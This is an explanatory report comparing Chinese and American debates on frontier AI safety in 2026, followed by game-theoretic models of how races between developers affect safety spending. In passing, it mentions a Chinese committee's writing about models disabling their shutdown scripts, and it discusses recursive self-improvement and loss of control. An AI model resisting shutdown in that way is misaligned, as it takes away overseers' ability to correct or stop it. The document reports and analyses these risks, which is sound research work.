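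So Xu was largely right about when Chinese developers would start to worry, but weak models don't explain why DeepSeek published so much less in April 2026 than Anthropic had published about a less capable model a year before. Anthropic had a written safety policy and employees who had joined to do safety work. DeepSeek had published no such policy, and neither its regulator nor, apparently, its investors were asking for one.

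If greater capability is enough to prompt safety work, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun should start publishing serious safety tests when their models can hack as well as GLM-5.3 could in August 2026. If they reach that level and publish nothing, the lack of people and rules requiring the work will look like the more important cause.

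## How does the argument over AI safety differ between China and the United States?

In the United States, some of the loudest warnings about catastrophic AI risk come from people who run or work for the leading AI companies. In China, they come mostly from scientists at universities and state-backed institutes. SemiAnalysis, the firm that counted Chinese safety disclosures, also surveyed 102 Chinese texts and compared them by type of author. Technical scientists raised frontier risks in 86 percent of their texts, legal scholars in 22 percent and officials in 23 percent.

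These groups have different powers. Officials at the internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market. Scientists can advise them, test models and give speeches, but they have no authority over DeepSeek. Legal scholars help shape the debate over a future AI law, but most of their texts leave out frontier risks. Zhou Hui seems unusual among them in wanting the State Council to be able to suspend a dangerous AI system.

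A gap of more than 60 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a survey this small. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on how the researchers chose the texts. Scientists who have spoken about AI risk are easier to find than those who haven't, so the 86 percent may be more representative of scientists who join this debate than of Chinese AI scientists in general. Visitors to the labs met few researchers with strong views on the subject. A count of texts that raise a risk also can't show how much the author worries about it, or whether anyone in power listened.

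### What the scientists and engineers say

Public statements in China need careful reading. According to Logogram, experts usually avoid contradicting Party policy but have a lot of freedom on questions the leadership hasn't settled. They don't seem to be performing for foreigners, since they gave many of their speeches on AI risk in Chinese to Chinese audiences, without promoting them abroad.

Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain and improve themselves. In 2023 he signed an American open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defenses, arguing that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. Logogram points out that BAAI has produced little safety research, so Huang's concern has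 had little effect on his own institute.

Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably, and at the time he was more worried about deepfake fraud than about AI-made weapons. Someone surveying Chinese views could count his speech as a warning about loss of control, though an American reader would probably understand that phrase differently. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

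Some Chinese engineers fear American companies more than the models. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of a viral blog post that Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek published on September 13, 2026. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip, and expects AI to match him within a year. He keeps working on AI because other companies would end his career in the same way if he stopped. His worst case is a society in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. He therefore sees cheap, open models as protection against that outcome, while many frontier safety researchers see them as part of the danger. The two sides could agree on how well a model can hack and still disagree about whether to publish its weights.

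Other Chinese developers may expect the Americans to solve the problem for them. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026) that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend. This could work for published training methods, but not for safeguards that run on an American company's servers.

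### Control against speed

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes the American argument as one of safety against speed, or how fast models should improve relative to people's ability to test and secure them. Lee thinks the main argument in China is about control against speed. "Control" here means the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order, and "speed" includes how quickly businesses and the public adopt AI. Channing Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that studies technological competition with China.

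According to Lee, the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator, CAC, favor control, while the state planning agency and the industry ministry favor speed because both are central to carrying out the AI+ plan and its 70 percent adoption target. Local officials also push for speed because they want to show results. Lee finds little sign of support for restraint in the army's published doctrine, in which the use of AI has been a formal objective since 2019.

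Her clearest evidence is the September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which set out six kinds of AI risk in a magazine affiliated with CAC. Chen began with political security, and warned that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to divide society. A convincing fabrication about a senior leader might spread fast enough to cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring, and more Chinese technology, but did not propose slowing down. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) read the essay similarly.

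Chen's essay fits the thesis well but is weak evidence for it. He runs an intelligence service whose duties include protecting the regime, so he would probably put political security first whatever other officials thought.

A warning published in mid-November by *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, is harder to reconcile with Lee's thesis. It was that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and might threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The warning is about the model itself, which Lee treats as the focus of the American debate. But *Qiushi* did not call for slower development either, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of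 policy.

The ministries don't divide neatly over safety. The committee that wrote about models disabling their shutdown scripts works under CAC, on Lee's "control" side. CAICT, which tests models for safety, belongs to the industry ministry, on the "speed" side. Lee acknowledges that the camps blur, and that a smaller group of officials and scientists works on frontier risks with much less authority.

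Her thesis is more accurate about what Chinese officials enforce than about what they write. Their warnings about loss of control appear in voluntary frameworks and journal articles, not in binding rules. Xi Jinping's demand in September that AI stay under "human control" is consistent with both the rules and the warnings, and Lee asks whose control he meant.

Sheehan told Thompson that the difference also arises because Americans have long interpreted all AI news in terms of AGI, so they treat every accident or solved math problem as evidence of how close it is. Xi sees AI mainly as a way to improve many industries, and China's leaders don't look at new evidence with AGI in mind. This may keep them from seeing catastrophe in every bug, but it could also make them slow to connect several small warnings.

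### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wanted this to happen worldwide, which he wrote would "require cooperation with China", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

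The same essay treated China as the main obstacle to slowing down. Amodei argued that American companies could do so only as far as their lead over authoritarian governments allowed, and he named the Chinese Communist Party as chief among them. To protect that lead, he called for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The argument is consistent if the aim is to give American companies time for safety work, but Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States held Chinese companies back.

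Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good AI governance. The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) summarizes other editorials in the Global Times and China Daily, which accused American companies of smearing China to justify export controls, runaway spending and rules that would keep out both American and Chinese competitors.

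Sheehan and Zhuang think the officials were mostly responding to what Amodei had written about China, and the events of the summer support this. In June and July, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said publicly that safety might require slowing down. Mainstream Chinese media covered some of this, but officials made no statement about it. They reacted only when the proposal came with an attack on the Party and a request for more export controls. The comparison isn't perfect, because Amodei's essay came out less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, when any American statement about China and AI was bound to attract more attention.

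Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more skepticism than rejection. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In private, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response. Such private remarks are hard to check, but people might also avoid publishing these views just after the Foreign Ministry had spoken.

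The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026) cited two experts who doubted the AI companies' motives. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down because each wanted only the others to do so. Li Yong called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. Ma's prediction seems to have been wrong, at least by the companies' own accounts, since Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in November that they had slowed some of their work. His suspicion about motives is harder to answer, because a company that is ahead gains from a general slowdown even if its fears are sincere.

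Chinese skepticism also comes from confidence in the state. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Straits Times, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. This would work only inside China, and only if officials noticed the system before it spread.

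Some Chinese writers think AI is less powerful than its makers suggest. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao sees few productivity gains outside the technology industry, despite enormous spending. People who share that view have little reason to want AI development to slow down.

### The Hong Kong forum

On December 2, two days after Amodei and Altman had each published another essay, senior Chinese scientists gave a fuller answer at a forum on AI cooperation and governance in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore hosted the forum. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's report of the panel's remarks.

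Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the forum that "development is paramount". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back progress. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives.

That exception covers a lot of what worries Amodei. It would also be difficult to apply. Xue Lan, the panel's moderator and the head of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, warned that the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. If he is right, regulators following Gao's rule might identify a dangerous system only after it had done something dangerous. They would need reliable tests before release, and possibly a delay long enough to run them.

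Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to letting a few chief executives set the pace for everyone and wanted evidence and market forces to set it instead. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and room for innovation. Regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, but neither China's chatbot rules nor American federal law requires anything similar to prevent severe harm from AI. Amodei's November essay proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, and that a US safety body have the power to block unsafe ones. He and Gong might disagree less about such requirements than the headlines suggest.

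The forum also complicates Sheehan and Zhuang's explanation, because Gao and Gong objected to slowing development itself, not just to how Amodei had written about China. But three panelists can't represent a whole research community, and Xue was noticeably more cautious than the other two. The organizers hadn't presented the forum as a rebuttal of anyone. Xinhua's report did not mention the argument over slowing down, and quoted the chairman of the host university's council as saying that AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do.

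### The split among Americans

The Americans were just as divided. On September 8, four days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes his posts, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon also claimed that executives played down the danger by sounding calmer in the press than they did in private, whereas Chinese critics accused Amodei of exaggerating it.

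President Trump took the opposite view to both men. He called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help only China. On September 22 he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than restrain it (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Before meeting Xi that week, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its lead under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable for what they built, but also to stay ahead of China.

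Trump and the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected the same proposed slowdown within days of each other. Trump thought it would let China win, while Chinese state media thought it was a plan to make China lose.

On September 29 the White House obtained a voluntary safety agreement, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews. It is similar in form to the *anquan* pledge that Chinese companies signed in 2024. Both governments have relied on companies' promises to prevent severe harm, while using law for things they care about more, such as political content in China and chip exports in the United States.

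| Who | What they fear most | View of a slowdown in autumn 2026 | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI | Losing control of advanced AI; for Amodei, also losing the lead over China | In favor, if others join | Slow their own models and lobby for laws |
| Employees such as Coxon | Self-improving superintelligence | In favor | Sign statements or resign |
| Trump administration | Losing to China | Against | Control exports and shape federal rules |
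| Chinese security and internet officials | Unrest, hostile propaganda and data leaks | No support in Chen's essay | Keep services from opening, or suspend them |
| Chinese scientists and advisers | Varies from unreliable models to human extinction | Mostly skeptical in public | Advise officials and test models |

American company heads can act on their own views about safety in a way that nobody in the Chinese debate has. If Amodei believes in pacing, he can delay his company's next model. In China, the founders of the leading developers rarely argue publicly about catastrophic risk, and the scientists who do don't control a leading commercial model. Zhipu's Tang Jie comes closest to both making the argument and controlling such a model. But if the Chinese government became convinced of the danger, it could act faster than the American government, because it already decides which chatbots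 may be released to the public.

### China's safety institutions

The scientists exert influence mainly through institutions that advise the state. The best known abroad is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and accurately describes it as a research network.

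CnAISDA is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, found that several members tested models but CnAISDA itself did not. The network structure means the government does not have to choose one institution to lead on AI safety, but it also leaves no member with a clear duty to examine each new Chinese model.

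The people involved in CnAISDA are better connected than its structure suggests. They include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize); and Xue Lan, the moderator in Hong Kong, who also advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues believe that many of them are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a role in global discussions. One member organization, a development center under the industry ministry, has done little work on AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry's interests.

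A year later, a gap remained between these institutions and the companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at China's main AI conference, held in Shanghai in July. Alvin Wang Graylin found that developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and mostly did not prioritize loss of control, though some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. He expected Chinese authorities to respond better to proposals for stopping criminals who use AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Several people he met also expressed support, unprompted, for an international standard for safety evaluations modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

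Some Chinese developers turned the American argument around, telling Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips, because companies short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. These developers would benefit from getting more chips, and their argument is less persuasive because the Chinese companies with the most chips have not published the most safety tests.

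### Self-improvement under other names

American safety researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement through software. Zilan Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Chinese researchers often describe a similar process in different terms, and that many of them expect it to involve the physical world.

In one version of the process, described by Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, a developer first builds a "brain" that can handle language and images and has a world model, which predicts how an environment will change. The developer then gives it "hands and feet" so that it can act. The results of each action go back into training, and the improved model acts again. Chinese researchers call this a closed loop. It should be slower than a loop made only of software, because robots need time to move things and collect data. But it suits a country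 with few advanced chips and a large robot industry, and Qian thinks those conditions helped make the idea popular.

But some Chinese labs have also been working on the software version of recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that recorded how agents used tools and fed the records directly back into training. The system also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither organization called its work recursive self-improvement. The institute called its work a "self-evolving closed loop" and linked it to the government's adoption targets.

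Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. A company gains from automating its programming whatever it believes about superintelligence, and a state laboratory has good reasons to describe its research in the government's terms. But a foreign analyst who searches Chinese documents for the American phrase will miss this work. A count of how often Chinese authors raise frontier risks could be too low for the same reason.

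The vocabulary has started to change, and by November 2026 Zhipu and Tencent were openly discussing recursive self-improvement. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond human ability. Graylin found something similar in Shanghai, where the labs defined AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work". A developer who expects self-improvement to stop at AI that is very good at human work will see it mainly as a way to build a better product, whereas Coxon and Amodei fear it will go further.

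## Why would a race lead developers to spend less on safety?

Safety work takes staff, time and computing power that a developer could use to improve its model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models to work out when this pressure makes companies accept more danger than they would like. These models can't show how any real company behaves, but they help identify which assumptions are needed to argue that racing reduces safety spending. In some of them, competition makes developers more careful.

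### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

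A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d (the paper writes this lead as Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below s − d. It then has two options:

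Cut safety and win: worth about s − d

Let the leader win: worth (1 − e) × s

The runner-up has no reason to cut safety if s − d ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by dropping its own level to just below 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because losing is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to it. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up would cut its level to just under 0.3 and win, because losing would be worth only 0.25.

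Both teams would be better off with a completely safe win for the leader, which would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up. But if the leader chose complete safety, the runner-up could win by taking fewer precautions, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to just under 0.8. The leader expects this, so it cuts its own precautions.

In this example, the runner-up takes more risk than the leader because it stays at 0.2. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which human players who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose the unsafe option.

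In the model, teams take fewer precautions as the gap between them narrows, and two teams that are exactly level take none, however mild their enmity. This suggests that leading American developers would cut their precautions as Chinese developers caught up. The model is less useful for judging the Chinese developers themselves, because in it only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a company far from first place can publish the weights of an AI system that helps criminals.

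### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, teams differ little in capability, and a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. The safety-performance tradeoff, the capability or speed a developer gives up for each unit of safety, is then steep.

The paper's formulas give the risks below for µ = 1 and e = 0.5, where n is the number of teams.

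| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability, c | c/(en − e + 1) | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | d/e | 42% | 67% |

When teams know nothing, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than a loss. The cut also adds ε/n to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. The gain equals the added risk of disaster when s = µ/(en), which is the formula for this case.

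Adding teams raises the risk in all three rows. When everybody's capability is public, this is because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams competing alone. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

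The paper's abstract also states that the danger increases as teams know more. The table partly contradicts this, since the risk is lower when teams know everybody's capability than when they know only their own. But with two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is higher when they know everybody's capability, at 42 percent compared with 33 percent. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but AI developers can't go back to that, because they can see from public rankings roughly how far ahead or behind they are.

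### When customers pay for safety

The teams in this model can't earn more by making their product safer, but ordinary companies often can. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains when this incentive is enough. The company and its buyers must both know how safe the product is, and the buyers must care. An unsafe product then sells for less and damages the company's reputation. When these conditions aren't fully met, liability law and regulation can partly compensate by making the company pay for harm or meet a minimum standard.

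These incentives are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and many of the people it might hurt never bought it. Askell and colleagues compare this with faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. The problem is more extreme for severe AI risks. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital has probably never dealt with the developer, so it can't punish the developer by taking its business elsewhere.

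When the harm does fall on customers, competition can raise safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a developer sells access to its model to other firms, which bear costs when the model is unsafe. The developer can charge them more for a safer model, and competition among these firms generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the competition is between the developer's customers, not between developers.

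This incentive is weaker for a developer that publishes its weights, because it can't charge access fees to firms that run the model themselves. The incentive also applies only to the kinds of safety that customers want. CAISI's tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 fit that pattern. The model resisted hijacking, which would hurt Zhipu's customers, but did not refuse requests to build exploits, which would mostly hurt other people.

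Askell and colleagues also doubt that being first is always an advantage. A company that enters the market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. If the benefits of being later are large, a developer gains little by cutting safety work to release a month sooner.

Competitors can even become too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it for a period first. The first to deploy gets a larger share of the market, but the other firm learns from its experience whether similar technology is safe. If the two systems are very alike and private testing isn't very reliable, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, and they may deploy later than would maximize their joint profit.

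The result depends on how dangerous the technology is likely to be. If the risk is low, the firms rush. If it is higher, they hold back and hope to learn from each other, and if it is very high, neither deploys until it has tested. Firms are more likely to rush when the reward for being first is larger or their systems are more similar. With similar systems, a rival's is probably safe if the firm's own is, so the firm has more to gain from an early start.

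Developers that trail the leaders seem to learn from them in this way, as Meta reportedly did when it released Llama. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe, which isn't possible once the developer has published the system's weights.

### Would more chips make developers safer?

Some Chinese developers told Alvin Wang Graylin in July 2026 that companies short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, provide a way to test that argument. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

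p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ p^θ

Here, s is the developer's odds of avoiding a disaster, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe, so a high θ means a steep safety-performance tradeoff.

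If a developer multiplies both budgets by k, its safety odds change by a factor of k^(α − θβ). More computing power therefore improves safety only if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If it quadruples both budgets, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1 (85 percent) when θ is 0.5, but fall to 2 to 1 (67 percent) when θ is 2.

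Real developers could change how they divide the computing power, so Jensen and colleagues calculated how identical competitors would choose to divide it. As before, cheaper computing power made the outcome safer when θ was below α/β and more dangerous when θ was above α/β.

American export controls affect one group of competitors much more than the other, and the gap between competitors influences how much they spend on safety. If safety work greatly reduces a developer's chance of winning, helping a weaker developer catch up can make everyone less safe, because close rivals have more reason to cut corners. A small subsidy to one developer can do the same. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect, because the favored developer gets so far ahead that it can win without neglecting safety.

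The Chinese developers' argument therefore holds in this model if the tradeoff is mild. If it is steep, the model gives some support to keeping Chinese developers behind. However, chip controls could also increase enmity, which raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was much less research on how computing power improves safety than on how it improves performance.

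### Can rivals slow down together?

In the models of Armstrong and Jensen, developers choose once and can't react to each other, whereas real developers watch their rivals for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Only when the better of the two firms' AI models is above the threshold could a disaster occur, and it could then end both firms' profits at any time.

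In the model, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single rate, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs. The cutoffs are easiest to understand if the danger above the threshold is constant.

If both firms race instead of pacing, which means keeping level with the threshold, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g and each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing together is worth more than pacing together, and neither firm will pace permanently. A firm that slows down alone gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a firm does better by slowing down even when its rival keeps racing. Between these two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what the firms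 expect from each other.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9, between them. For two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit and racing 0.345, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a committed racer gets only 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. So if either firm is sure the other will race, its best choice is to race too.

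A hazard that is low compared with the growth in profits makes racing more likely, but it doesn't make the race safe, because a race that goes on forever at a constant risk eventually ends in disaster. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If g rose to 0.8 in this example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and under constant danger a hazard of 0.9 would rule out endless racing.

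In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses whether to wait. Huawei's Eric Xu suggested much the same for Chinese developers in September. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends only on the most capable AI model, so the follower adds none by racing. This assumption is doubtful for open-weight developers, whose models may have weaker safeguards than the leader's. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing too, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth.

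Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can work on a model privately for some time, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the hazard is between the cutoffs, pacing may survive a short delay but not a long one. Armstrong and colleagues found that information could increase the danger, but they studied information about capability in a race where nobody can respond. In that setting, a team that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating.

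In this model, the firms choose their speed, and the threshold rises at the same rate whatever they do. Racing is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety work, not because the firms move money away from it.

### More rivals and bigger prizes

China has nine leading AI developers, compared with three in the United States. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that adding competitors makes a race more dangerous even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed.

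When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they race even though each expects to lose more than it gains from AGI. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer when the number of firms is below the threshold and more dangerous when it is above.

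China's nine developers would be under more pressure than the three American ones only if all nine were trying to reach AGI first. In 2026 most of the nine were well behind and were competing for customers, investors and programmers' attention.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the prize. The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety and chooses how much to spend on making its models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each dangerous stage.

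Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total danger. If a single rule set the same pace for every lab, the labs' joint interest would be to accept the month whenever V was at least r, the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. A lab in a race weighs the same month differently:

- With N labs, it counts only V/N of the benefit, because its own models cause only part of the danger.
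- It loses r, plus some of its chance of winning a commercial prize. That loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

Multiplying both sides by N shows that the lab accepts the delay only if V is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, this is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month. The threshold under the common rule is only 0.25 percent, so a racing lab needs 33 times as much benefit to accept the delay.

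| Three labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for a prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the extra danger we attribute to the contest for the prize depends on what we remove first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, which is 91 percent of the 69-point reduction from a common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the causes reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores most of the danger is also more willing to take risks for a prize.

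These figures are illustrative rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so the model can't be used to confirm that labs would race this hard. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk instead, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes spending half their computing power on research the labs' best choice.

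If labs spent more on safety, they would also do more capability research, which would offset much of the benefit. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would increase their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, and the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

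One lab's restraint also has a limited effect. If the lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would still be 57 percent. With a smaller prize, rivals could even speed up in response to modest restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic because rivals in their model slow down when one firm credibly promises to be careful.

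Gan also finds a benefit to openness. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Chinese developers publish more than their American rivals, but this is still far from every lab publishing at once. A developer that releases a model's weights after finishing it has still had a head start, and the leading American companies keep most of their capability research private. Gan's model also leaves out the criminals who could download the weights.

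### What if safety is cheap or second place still pays?

Most of the danger in these models comes from assuming that more safety means much less performance and that only one developer can win the prize. Changing either assumption greatly changes the danger.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the risk depends heavily on this tradeoff. With two teams, public capabilities and e = 0.5, raising µ from 1 to 10 cuts the risk from 42 to 5 percent, because skill then matters so much more than skimping on safety that the leader can usually be careful and still win. In Jensen and colleagues' model, θ can even be negative, which means that better performance makes safety easier to achieve. They suggest that this might happen where only safe systems would sell, as with self-driving cars.

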